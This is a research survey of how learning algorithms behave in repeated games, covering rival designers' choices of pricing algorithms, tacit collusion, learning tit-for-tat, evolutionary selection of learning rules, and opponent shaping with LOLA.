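The designers' game is easiest to analyse when each designer chooses only a learning rate. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study two naive learners in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means charging a high price. Such learners end up defecting, but the designers also collect the profits earned during learning, with later profits discounted.

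With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the slope that pushes the co-player towards defection is 1 + x, where x is the learner's own probability of cooperating. A faster learner lowers x sooner, which reduces this slope, so the co-player keeps cooperating for longer. The faster learner gains from defecting earlier and from exploiting a more cooperative co-player. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that whenever T − R is at least P − S, each designer wants to learn faster, whatever the other does. The designers' game then has no equilibrium unless something caps the learning rate.

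The incentive can reverse when P − S is larger. With T = 9, R = 8, P = −1 and S = −3, the slope is proportional to 2 − x, so a learner that defects sooner also makes its co-player defect sooner. Suppose both learners start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating and the discount rate is 1 per unit of time. The best reply to a learning rate of 1 is then about 0.91, and the two designers' rates are best replies to each other when both are about 0.48.

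According to the learning equations, cooperation at that rate takes about 2.5 units of time to disappear, compared with 1.2 if both designers choose a rate of 1. About 92% of the total discounted weight falls within those 2.5 units, so the designers lose little from the eventual defection. The agents never learn to reciprocate, and high prices last only because both designers have chosen slow learners. A learning rate that suits rival designers in one prisoner's dilemma can therefore be a poor choice in another.

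### A million pairs of Q-learners

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025), each designer chooses three hyperparameters. Two Q-learners set whole-number prices from 0 to 6, and each remembers only its rival's last price. Production costs nothing. The seller with the lower price serves the whole market, where demand is 6 minus that price. If their prices are equal, the sellers split the demand.

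If both sellers charge 3, they earn 4.5 each, the most they can share equally. A seller that undercuts to 2 earns 8 in that round. Undercutting remains profitable until both charge 1 and earn 2.5 each, which is the competitive outcome.

Carissimo and colleagues allowed ten values each for the learning rate, the exploration rate and the discount factor. Each designer could therefore choose from 1,000 settings, which made a million possible pairings. They ran every pairing 40 times for 40,000 rounds. Each designer's payoff was the average profit over all rounds, including those in which the agents were still learning.

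They found a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22. These settings are also the best reply to most settings a rival could choose. Prices at the equilibrium are noisy, and profits are only slightly above the competitive level.

The low discount factor is surprising, because the designers weight all 40,000 rounds equally but choose agents that barely look ahead. The threat of later punishment has little effect on such agents. Even a permanent return to the competitive price would deter undercutting from a price of 3 only if γ exceeded (8 − 4.5)/(8 − 2.5), or 0.64, and from a price of 2 only if γ exceeded 0.4. Reciprocity is therefore an unlikely source of the small extra profit.

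The pairs on the Pareto front are all asymmetric. One agent learns fast, explores often and values the future, while the other learns slowly, explores cautiously and is short-sighted. The slow, cautious agent earns more, in some pairs because it learns to exploit the other's random prices. A designer would probably not choose to supply the agent that earns less. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require someone to design the algorithms jointly, which they call orchestration. A platform that supplies pricing algorithms to competing sellers could do this.

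The exact equilibrium is less certain than the general pattern. Each best reply is the highest of 1,000 noisy averages, so near ties may have been settled by chance. The grid also contained only constant exploration rates. Carissimo and colleagues argue that designers would not let exploration fade over time, but they did not include that option in the game.

The result also depends on whether profits made during learning count toward a designer's score. When Carissimo and colleagues scored only the agents' final strategies, the equilibrium moved to an exploration rate of 0.44 and a discount factor of 0.99. Under this scoring, profits lost to exploration during learning do not count against a designer.

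### Designers who train their agents first

A company could train its agent in a simulator before letting it set real prices. Luo and colleagues study this case. In their setup, designers choose a kind of trained strategy and a rule for adapting it during play.

They sort the strategies using two measures, both based on an agent's expected discounted profit averaged over all possible starting situations. Paired cooperativeness is this average for a strategy and for its training partner when the two play each other. Cooperative robustness is the same two averages when the strategy plays against a best reply to it. If there are several best replies, the measure uses the one that leaves the strategy with the least profit.

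Tit-for-tat is robust in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because a patient co-player does best by cooperating with it. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates just as well with a copy of itself but can be much less robust. With the usual payoffs, a co-player that always defects earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, while win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5.

Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and selected three groups from the resulting 1,000 strategies. "Less colluding" strategies cooperated little with their training partners. "Colluding" strategies cooperated well with them but did badly against a best reply. "Robust colluding" strategies did well in both cases. Designers had ten options. They could combine any of the three groups with a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, or choose a random table with a learning rate of 0.5. The simulations never paired a strategy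 with its own training partner.

When both sellers had a production cost of 1 per unit, there was one equilibrium in which both designers chose a colluding strategy with a learning rate of 0.5. The sellers reached about 70% on an index where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. Over all 10,000 rounds, including the time spent adapting, their profits averaged about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. In another equilibrium, the designers randomised among colluding and robust colluding strategies, and the index reached about 50%.

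Robust strategies help sustain these equilibria because they make cooperation a good reply. A colluding strategy is easier to exploit, but a high learning rate lets it adapt before it loses much. When the sellers have equal costs, neither has a special advantage in a price war.

With only 3,000 rounds, an agent has less time to recover from a bad start. Luo and colleagues report an equilibrium in which designers 83% of the time choose a robust strategy with the slowest learning rate, and otherwise choose a less colluding strategy. The payoffs imply that average profits are about a fifth of the way from competition to monopoly, down from roughly a third in the mixed equilibrium of the longer game.

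Unequal costs weaken collusion further. When one seller's cost fell to 0.8, its designer always chose a less collusive strategy, since a cheaper producer gains more from undercutting. The other designer mostly chose a robust strategy that hardly adapted, and collusion did not last. An earlier study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues found about 76% on the same index with a larger cost difference, but it gave both sellers the same algorithm settings. Letting each designer choose separately seems to have removed much of that collusion.

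Luo and colleagues also tested agents built on the language model GPT5-mini, in games with four prices and 50 rounds. Designers chose among six combinations of instructions and records of earlier play. Two combinations were equilibria when both designers used them, and both brought profits close to the monopoly level. One gave the agent a record of play against tit-for-tat and instructions to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other gave it a record of play against a robust Q-learner but no strategic instructions. Agents without any record usually charged the competitive price, whereas the successful agents had already seen examples of high prices holding.

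### Why the two studies disagree

Carissimo and colleagues found near-competitive prices among rival designers, whereas Luo and colleagues found substantial collusion. The number of rounds alone cannot explain this difference, because Luo and colleagues used the shorter games. The studies also differ in how much of the learning counts toward the designers' payoffs. Carissimo and colleagues' agents start from scratch, and every mistake lowers their designers' payoffs. Luo and colleagues' agents are trained beforehand, and mistakes during that training don't affect payoffs.

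That training does not require an agreement between rivals, since a company can train two copies of an agent in its own simulator. But Luo and colleagues gave the simulator the same costs and product qualities as the market, and a real company might not know its rival's costs.

Q-learners trained from scratch can need about a million rounds to learn to collude, so a score taken over 40,000 rounds mostly reflects their early learning. Newer methods learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used agents with neural networks, which apply what they learn about one price to similar prices, and some pairs learned to collude within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of simulations, the agents learned punishments that made a one-round price change unprofitable. However, both sellers used the same algorithm, and deterring a single price cut is easier than deterring a designer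 from choosing a different algorithm.

The two studies also gave designers different options. Carissimo and colleagues let designers pick any discount factor, and they chose a low one, while Luo and colleagues fixed it at 0.95 during training. In Luo and colleagues' market, unlike the other, a small price cut attracts only some of the rival's customers. Either difference could make collusion easier, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

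Luo and colleagues' results depend heavily on which options designers can choose from, so an equilibrium among ten options may not hold when an eleventh is added. When they offered only colluding and robust colluding strategies, but more learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, the equilibrium they report contained only robust strategies, and the collusion index was about 40%. In another test, designers chose among agents using upper confidence bounds, a rule that favours prices with high average profits but adds a bonus for rarely tried ones. These agents colluded more than the Q-learners did, but a Q-learner with a random table was a good reply to most of them and entered the equilibrium once designers could choose it.

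Designers may also prefer a different kind of algorithm. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a language-model agent that read a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and set a probability for each price. Over 2,000 rounds, it earned 71 to 72% of total profits against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. A seller facing one of those algorithms would have good reason to adopt the language-model agent, but when both sellers used it, prices fell close to the competitive level.

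Another version set a price every round after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices. Two copies of this agent kept prices high. But when the agent faced an algorithm that used the observed prices to calculate what every alternative price would have earned, the algorithm took 71% of the profits over 300 rounds. High profits against a copy therefore don't show that a rival designer would choose the same agent.

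These results also weaken a test that Carissimo and colleagues propose for regulators. Under this test, steady high prices are evidence that designers coordinated, because such prices were not an equilibrium in their game. But pretrained agents can apparently sustain high prices even when each designer chooses selfishly.

### Making cooperation the best choice

Designers could instead build algorithms that make cooperation worthwhile for their rivals. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), look for a learning equilibrium, a pair of learning algorithms that forms a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game. They also want the pair to maximise an agreed welfare function, such as the sum of the players' rewards.

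Their proposal, learning tit-for-tat, applies tit-for-tat to the learning process. The agent learns one strategy that maximises the welfare function and another that minimises its counterpart's reward. It normally follows the first. If it finds that its counterpart is not learning to maximise the same welfare function, it switches to the second for a limited time and then returns to cooperation.

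Clifton and Riché first assume that each agent can check whether its counterpart is following the agreed algorithm. They divide play into blocks, and if one agent departs from the algorithm in one block, the other punishes it throughout the next. They present a proof that this scheme is a learning equilibrium when designers care about long-run average reward, under several technical conditions, including that no mistake does permanent damage.

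However, one block of punishment can be too lenient. Suppose T is 5.9 in the usual prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative strategy always cooperates, and all blocks are equally long. A counterpart that defects throughout one block and accepts punishment in the next averages (5.9 + 1)/2 = 3.45 a round, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The theorem's conditions require punishment to be worse than cooperation, but they allow this case, where designers would need longer punishments.

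### When designers cannot see each other's algorithms

Companies rarely show each other their code, so an agent may have to infer its counterpart's algorithm from its actions. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), use a statistical test for this. The agent estimates how likely its counterpart's recent actions would be if the counterpart were learning to maximise total reward with the agreed method. It compares this with their likelihood under a flexible model that can fit any behaviour. If the cooperative explanation fits clearly worse, the agent punishes its counterpart.

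The designer must decide how strictly an agent tests whether its counterpart is cooperating. A strict test catches more defectors but sometimes leads the agent to punish a cooperative counterpart, while a lenient test makes the agent easier to exploit. Clifton and Riché measured this tradeoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 4,000 rounds, two agents with the strictest test averaged −1.28 and −1.20, and two with the most lenient test averaged −1.11 each. But when the lenient agent faced one built to defect whenever it expected to pass the lenient test, the exploiter averaged −0.98 and the lenient agent −1.41. Against the strict test, the same exploiter averaged only −1.81.

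Clifton and Riché then let one designer choose how strict its test should be, while the other chose between learning tit-for-tat and an exploiter. In the equilibrium, the second designer used an exploiter 12% of the time, and the players averaged −1.23 and −1.08, both much better than under mutual defection. The exact mix is uncertain because standard errors of up to 0.1 are as large as many of the differences between options. In longer games, learning tit-for-tat eventually cooperated with every opponent in this comparison.

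For the test to work, designers must also agree on more than a welfare function, because it recognises cooperation only from a particular family of learning algorithms. In the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a grid, several paths to a coin can be equally good. Clifton and Riché found that an agent could mistake a different but equally cooperative path for defection. They avoided this by encouraging the agents to vary their choices, and report that early experiments needed a fair amount of hyperparameter tuning. So it is unclear how well the test would work with a cooperative algorithm that the test's designer had not anticipated.

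### When designers disagree about what is fair

Even designers who want to cooperate may prefer different welfare functions. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players must choose the same concert. If both choose Bach, one receives 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each receives 2, and if they choose differently, both receive nothing. Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. If one designer maximises the total and the other maximises the smaller payoff, their agents choose different concerts and both receive nothing.

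Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. They used one training method similar to learning tit-for-tat and another designed to shape what the co-player learns. The agents usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome looks cooperative. In games with several defensible outcomes, performance fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In a version of the Coin Game, some agents punished a counterpart for pursuing a more equal outcome because they mistook this for defection.

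To fix this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions and let it switch between them when it noticed a disagreement. In the concert game, coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts either outcome will end up with whichever one a stubborn counterpart prefers, so designers have a reason to make their agents stubborn. The table shows the choice designers face, assuming that two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time and that early mismatches don't count.

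| | Designer 2: flexible | Designer 2: insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1: flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Designer 1: insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This has the same structure as Chicken, since a designer gains from insisting only if the other designer is flexible. If both insist, each hoping the other has built a flexible agent, neither gets anything.

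## Which learning rules does evolutionary selection favour?

Competition can shape learning algorithms even if designers never think about their rivals, because designers may copy whichever algorithm has earned the most. Researchers model this as evolution on two timescales. In the short run, an agent keeps its learning rule and uses it to change its strategy. In the long run, rules spread or die out according to how much their users earn. The model can describe animals and people, who pass on their ways of learning through offspring or imitation, or serve as an outer search for learning rules.

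Selection does not inherently favour cooperation. Geng and colleagues point out that natural selection among strategies and reinforcement learning within one agent follow similar equations, and that both lead from cooperation to defection unless another mechanism intervenes. Selection among learning rules might therefore produce agents that learn to defect sooner. Whether it does depends on the game, which rules compete, and which agents interact.

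### A rule that seeks total payoff and equality

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compares two learning rules. Players remember only the previous round, so a strategy consists of a probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each combination of the two players' last actions. At each learning step, a player considers a slightly different strategy, with probabilities shifted by at most 0.1. A selfish learner adopts the new strategy if it would earn more against the co-player's current strategy. A selfish learner is thus a naive learner that tries random changes instead of following a gradient.

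The other rule is called fairness-mediated team learning. A team learner judges the new strategy by one of two aims, either raising the two players' total payoff or shrinking the difference between their payoffs. It picks the first aim with probability

ω = exp[ −(π₁ − π₂)² / (2σ²) ]

and the second aim otherwise. Here π₁ and π₂ are the players' current payoffs, and σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, a team learner always pursues total payoff when payoffs are equal, does so 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and only 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

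McAvoy and colleagues first tested the rules in a donation game, where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the co-player gains 2. They started 100,000 pairs from random strategies and let each pair learn until neither player had changed its strategy for 10,000 steps. Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection. When a team learner replaced one of the selfish learners, more than 99% of pairs cooperated.

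A pair that starts in mutual defection shows how one team learner can have this effect. Payoffs are equal but low, so the team learner begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. The selfish learner keeps defecting and earns more, so the team learner turns to its second aim and adjusts its strategy to narrow the gap. As it alternates between the two aims, it eventually learns to cooperate much more often after the co-player has cooperated than after it has defected. Cooperation then becomes the selfish learner's best response, so the selfish learner moves towards it. For strategies that respond only to the co-player's last move, the required difference in the probability of cooperating is the threshold c/b from Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis, which is one half in this game.

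Neither total payoff nor equality works as a learner's only objective. A learner that optimised only for total payoff usually ended up cooperating with a selfish learner that defected. One that optimised only for equality got equal payoffs, but they were often low. One that combined equality with its own payoff did little better than a selfish learner.

### Why the rule wins only if selection is slow

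To find out which rule spreads, McAvoy and colleagues consider a large population whose members meet at random and learn for n steps. Let a(team, selfish) be a team learner's average payoff against a selfish learner after those n steps, and define the other three payoffs in the same way. If x is the share of team learners, the two rules earn on average

f(team) = x a(team, team) + (1 − x) a(team, selfish)

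f(selfish) = x a(selfish, team) + (1 − x) a(selfish, selfish)

Under the replicator equation, a standard model of selection, the share x of the population using the team rule grows at the rate x [f(team) − f̄], where f(team) is the rule's payoff and f̄ is the average payoff in the population. A rule therefore spreads whenever its payoff is above the average.

The outcome depends on n, the number of learning steps. In the donation game with fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning wins because the team learner has made sacrifices that have not yet changed its co-player's behaviour. Two team learners would do better than two selfish ones, but each player gains by learning selfishly, so the choice of learning rule is itself a prisoner's dilemma. With somewhat more steps, either rule can persist once it is common. With more than about 60 steps, team learning does better whatever the rest of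 the population uses, and it can spread even if only one learner in a thousand uses it at first.

Sixty steps would be a long time if agents had to learn from actual play, but the model calculates payoffs exactly, for games that last 1,000 rounds on average. It also counts only what players earn after n steps, so a large n leaves out the team learner's early losses. A similar choice mattered in the studies of rival designers, where counting profits made during learning changed which settings the designers chose.

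In the games studied, the team learner never earns more than its selfish partner. Selfish learning can still die out because selfish learners also meet each other and do badly. In the donation game, both players earn roughly 1 in the long run if at least one is a team learner, and 0.06 if both are selfish. A rare team learner earns about 1 while the selfish majority earns about 0.06. But if 99% of the population are team learners, a selfish learner earns about 0.99, almost as much as a team learner.

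Selection against selfish learners therefore becomes very weak once team learning is common. A third rule could spread if it earned slightly more than 1 against team learners, and this contest between two rules can't exclude that. McAvoy and colleagues describe team learning as perhaps one of many rules that can beat selfish learning.

Which learning rule selection favours also depends on who interacts with whom. If agents interact with a few neighbours and copy the successful ones, team learners tend to form clusters and meet each other more often. McAvoy and colleagues calculate that team learning remains stable in such networks and may need fewer learning steps to take over.

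### Games where the rule gets stuck

Team learning works less well in some Stag Hunts. When R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, two defectors earn a total of 4. If one of them cooperates alone, the total falls to 3, so a team learner rejects the change. Their payoffs are already equal, so the second aim doesn't favour the change either. Even two team learners can keep defecting, although mutual cooperation would give them a total of 8. This can happen in any game where (S + T)/2 is below P, including some prisoner's dilemmas.

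| Game | T, R, P, S | Best total reached by two selfish learners | Best total reached with one team learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 6% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, lone cooperation lowers the total | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 3% | 20% |
| Stag Hunt, lone cooperation raises the total | 4, 5, 2, 1 | 63% | 90% |
| Stag Hunt, lone cooperation lowers the total | 3, 4, 2, 0 | 38% | 60% |
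| Chicken | 4, 3, −1, 0 | 25% | 98% |

In the games with this trap, having one team learner still makes a pair less likely to reach mutual defection in the first place. Given enough learning steps, selection favours team learning in every game in the table. But team learning succeeds unusually often in the donation game, and in the second prisoner's dilemma four out of five pairs still miss the best outcome.

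Selection also does not favour equality for its own sake. In a version of Chicken with T = 9, the players' combined payoff is highest when one cooperates and the other defects. Selfish pairs reach this maximum more than 99% of the time, but only 22% of them end with equal payoffs. When one player is a team learner, more than 99% of pairs do. Selection barely favours one rule over the other here, because the replicator equation depends on average payoffs and not on how players divide them.

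McAvoy and colleagues also tuned σ separately for each game. They tried 100 values, averaged 1,000 runs for each, and usually kept the one that gave the team learner the highest payoff against a selfish learner. The chosen values ranged from 0.01 in a Stag Hunt to 1 in a prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best. Team learning was therefore fitted in advance to both the game and its only rival, while the selfish rule had no such setting to tune. A single value of 0.25 gave qualitatively similar results across the main examples, which suggests that the general pattern doesn't depend on this tuning. However, σ still depends on the scale of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by ten would leave the game unchanged but require a σ ten times larger for the team learner to behave the same way.

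Some evidence from people is consistent with a concern for fairness. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against an undisclosed computer program. Cooperation paid participants equally well against a generous program and an extortionate one, which always kept the larger share of the gains. In both cases, participants cooperated about 31% of the time at first. By the end, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate one. Selfish learning alone doesn't easily explain this difference, but the result doesn't show that people use this particular rule or that selection produced it.

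### When noisy learning pays

A simpler question is whether selection makes learners more accurate. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, study agents that play a single-round game many times without remembering earlier rounds. At each step, one agent compares its current payoff π with the payoff π′ it would have received from its other action. It switches with probability

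1 / (1 + exp[ −β(π′ − π) ])

The number β is the agent's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0, the agent decides by a coin toss. As β grows, the agent switches more reliably to whichever action has the higher payoff.

In the long run, sensitivity (β) evolves. Agents from a large population meet at random, those with higher average payoffs reproduce more, and their offspring inherit their β with occasional small changes. Greater sensitivity carries no penalty for extra mental effort, so any advantage of noise has to come from the game.

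In prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity often grows without limit. With the usual payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, the model's equations give an average payoff of 0.34 to each of two agents with β = 2. If one of them has β = 5, it earns 0.49 and the other −0.02. If both have β = 5, each earns only 0.11. Selection favours greater sensitivity because each agent does better by being more sensitive, but when both are more sensitive, both discover the advantage of defecting and earn less.

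Chicken, which biologists call the snowdrift game, works differently. Couto and colleagues use payoffs of T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.1 and P = 0. An agent's average payoff depends on both sensitivities as follows.

| | Co-player has β = 2 | Co-player has β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has β = 2** | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| **Agent has β = 16** | 0.63 | 0.73 |

An agent does better by being noisy against a sensitive co-player and sensitive against a noisy one. Suppose the noisy agent is cooperating while the sensitive one defects. Switching would lower the noisy agent's payoff by only 0.1, so it still switches with probability 0.45 at its next chance to revise. Both agents then defect and get nothing, so the sensitive agent soon gives in, as it would to an opponent that refused to back down, and cooperates to get 0.1. The noisy agent now gets 1.5. Leaving this better position would lower its payoff by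 0.5, so it is less likely to switch by accident, with a probability of 0.27.

With these payoffs, sensitivity settles at about 5.58, where the agents average 0.63 each. Two perfectly accurate learners would average 0.80, and mutual cooperation would bring 1. Selection keeps the noise because it gives an agent an advantage over its co-player.

Noise can be more useful to both agents in a Stag Hunt. When P − S exceeds R − T, very sensitive agents spend nearly all their time in mutual defection. An agent that occasionally cooperates by mistake gives its co-player a reason to cooperate too. Couto and colleagues find that in some Stag Hunts, a population with one level of sensitivity splits into groups with different levels. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports a related effect without selection among learning rules. Two agents that did not know the payoffs of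 a repeated Stag Hunt reached its best outcome when they learned slowly and were prone to mistakes.

Couto and colleagues found that the endpoint of evolution depends on the learning rule as well as the game. A noise level that evolved under one rule is therefore a poor guide to the best noise level for another.

The mix of learners in a population can matter as much as any individual setting. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, the populations with varied learning rates that came close to full cooperation did so through generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. An outer search that found a single best learning rate and gave it to every agent would remove the variation that produced cooperation.

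### Exploration in larger groups

*Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) applies selection to Q-learners in public goods games. Each agent either contributes, which reduces its own payoff by 1, or contributes nothing. If k members of the group contribute, every member receives a reward f(k). The agents have no memory of earlier rounds. They choose actions at random but favour those with higher estimated value. A higher value of the temperature parameter weakens this preference, so the agents explore more.

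Even without selection, the learners contributed for reasons that had little to do with their own interests. In one game with five agents, f(k) was 0.9k, so contributing always reduced an agent's payoff by 0.1, although each agent would earn 3.5 if all contributed. At the study's temperature of 0.5, an agent with accurate estimates would contribute about 45% of the time. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, agents contributed 85% of the time. An agent's reward depended mostly on the other four, so it could easily credit its own contribution with rewards they had produced. This resembles the mistaken cooperation of the memoryless learners described earlier.

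Mintz and Fu then added births and deaths. At each step, every agent had the same small probability r of dying, so it had an average of 1/r steps to learn. Agents with high average payoffs were more likely to become parents of new agents. Alongside these simulations, they used equations to test whether a mutant with a slightly higher temperature would do better than the existing population. They repeated this test at temperatures from 0.05 to 1 in many three-player games.

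Selection raised the temperature, lowered it, or brought it to an intermediate value, depending on the game's reward function. When the reward for three contributions exceeded 3, selection favoured more exploration if the reward for two contributions was above a threshold. When the maximum reward was smaller, selection mostly favoured less exploration.

Some of these games aren't social dilemmas. If rewards rise from 0 to 3, 6 and 10 as more agents contribute, each contribution earns the contributor more than it costs, so even a selfish agent should contribute. If the maximum reward is below 3, at least one additional contribution must return less than it costs. The games with lower maximums are therefore more relevant to cooperation, and in those games selection mostly reduced exploration.

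In the simulations, however, contributions first rose with temperature and then fell towards one half as choices became random, so less exploration does not necessarily mean more cooperation. Selection acts on an agent's payoff relative to others, and the temperature that raises this payoff may not be the one that produces the most contributions. The equations replace each reward with its average, so agents with the same temperature learn in the same way. In the simulations, agents often diverged after different early choices. Mintz and Fu report that the simulations generally supported the equations, but they lacked the computing power to check this more widely.

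### Evolving what an agent finds rewarding

Another kind of search keeps the learning rule fixed and evolves the reward the agent learns from. An agent may learn to cooperate because its reward increases when a co-player does well, but selection still depends on the payoffs of the original game.

*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) is an early example with neural networks. The experiments used the games Cleanup and Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back once an area is bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group loses its future supply. Agents could also tag each other, which took 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

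Each agent had an action module, which chose what to do, and a small reward module, which computed an extra reward from how much each of the five players had recently earned. This was added to the game's own reward, which came from apples and penalties. Reinforcement learning trained the action module on the combined reward during play. Evolution adjusted the reward module's weights, the learning rate and a setting that encouraged exploration. The population contained 50 action modules, and each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

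Wang and colleagues compared two ways of evolving the reward module. In the individual version, each agent had its own reward module, and selection favoured agents that scored well themselves. In the shared version, the reward modules formed a separate population, and all five players in an episode used the same one. Selection favoured reward modules whose groups earned the most in total. Selection among action modules still depended on each agent's own score.

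They also varied who played with whom. Random matching drew five agents from the whole population. Assortative matching ranked agents by their recent cooperation and grouped those with similar ranks. They measured cooperation by the time an agent spent cleaning in Cleanup, and by how far its score fell below the average in Harvest.

Without a reward module, the group's total score fell to about 0 in Cleanup. In Harvest it levelled off at about 400, roughly what agents get by taking all the apples as fast as they can. Individual modules with random matching did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Assortative matching did not help without a reward module, but combining it with individual modules produced high scores. Shared modules scored just as well with random matching. Their scores also equalled those from the inequality-averse reward that Hughes and colleagues designed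 by hand.

The shared version builds a form of assortative matching into the experiment without an explicit matching step. A shared reward module never meets a different reward module in the same episode, so a selfish module can't profit from a generous one. When all five players share a module, ranking modules by the group's total score gives the same order as ranking them by the average player's score, which is a fifth of the total. The method depends on everyone in the group having the same module. One designer can ensure this when building a whole team of agents, but rival designers can't impose a reward module on each other.

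Wang and colleagues also separated the two kinds of module to guard against overfitting to particular co-players, since each reward module then worked with many randomly chosen action modules. This gives some protection within the population, but it does not test what happens when one player has learned from a different reward.

The evolved rewards also differed between games. The reward module combined two internal signals, and in Cleanup the weight on one of them ended close to zero, while in Harvest both weights were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that in Cleanup it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding, whereas in Harvest something also had to restrain them from overharvesting. If so, the search found a motivation suited to each game rather than a general motivation to cooperate. The paper does not report testing a module evolved in one game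 on agents learning the other. The module also had exact information about every player's rewards, which agents outside a simulation would rarely have.

Other results suggest that individual rewards need not evolve to be selfish. In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2018) let each learner inherit four numbers that set how rewarding it finds each outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. Selection depended on the game's actual payoffs. Rewards that made mutual cooperation pleasant and being exploited unpleasant tended to be stable, while purely generous rewards evolved only under special conditions. Rewards that always led to defection were also successful, so selection did not guarantee cooperation.

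Dridi and Akçay matched their learners at random, as Wang and colleagues did in their less successful version. But Dridi and Akçay's pairs stayed together for the whole game, so an agent could influence what its partner learned and benefit from it later. Wang and colleagues' agents met in groups of five and changed co-players after each episode. Lasting partnerships may partly substitute for assortative matching, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

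An evolutionary search can also change the game itself. Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2010), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, evolved the payoffs that learners received, while requiring that the game remain a valid prisoner's dilemma. The search quickly found payoffs that encouraged mutual cooperation. This is useful to someone who can set the rewards, but it fits the game to the learners, so the result is little evidence of how they would behave in a dilemma whose payoffs were not chosen to help them cooperate.

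*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) uses an evolutionary model to measure how much agents gain from being able to infer what others believe and want. The goal is cooperation across many environments, which a reward evolved for a single game does not provide. Most of the studies in this section compare two learning rules or vary a single setting. Other searches give selection many more candidates by evolving complete strategies for tournaments or having language models rewrite programs.

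## Can a learned update rule lead other learners to cooperate?

The evolutionary models compared learning rules that people had written, with at most a few adjustable numbers. An outer search can also start with a nearly blank rule, a neural network whose thousands of weights determine how an agent's strategy changes after each match. Lee and colleagues ran such a search and called the result DUOS, short for Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its own behaviour or updates to steer what a co-player learns. With earlier shaping methods, this can produce cooperation, but it easily produces exploitation instead.

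### Anticipating the co-player's next step

A naive learner adjusts its strategy φ to raise its expected reward V(φ, ψ), as if the co-player's strategy ψ were fixed. Foerster and colleagues changed this objective in a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner about to take one gradient step. It then maximises the reward it will receive after that step:

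V(φ, ψ + Δψ), where Δψ = η ∇ψ V′(φ, ψ)

Here V′ is the co-player's expected reward, η is its learning rate, and the gradient is with respect to ψ. The step Δψ depends on φ, so the LOLA agent's gradient includes both the direct effect of φ on the agent's reward and the effect of φ on the co-player's next learning step.

The second part favours reciprocity, because a co-player learns to cooperate only if the agent reciprocates enough of the co-player's cooperation. When the agent becomes slightly more reciprocal, the co-player's next step moves further towards cooperation, or less far towards defection, and the agent benefits. A naive learner's update leaves out this benefit, because it arrives only after the co-player has changed.

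In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while naive learners averaged −1.98. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners, but only 66.4% of the time when they had to estimate their gradients from sampled play. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA showed that self-interested agents can learn socially optimal behaviour if they have the right learning rule.

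In the designers' game, choosing LOLA also earns more than choosing a naive learner, whichever of the two the other designer picks. Against a naive learner, a designer earns −1.28 with LOLA and −1.99 with another naive learner. Against LOLA, the payoffs are −1.04 with LOLA and −1.54 with a naive learner. Two designers who choose LOLA therefore end up close to full cooperation. A more elaborate version that models its co-player as a LOLA learner earned only −1.17 against LOLA, so it offered no advantage. Both designers choosing LOLA has been shown to be an equilibrium only among the rules that Foerster and colleagues compared.

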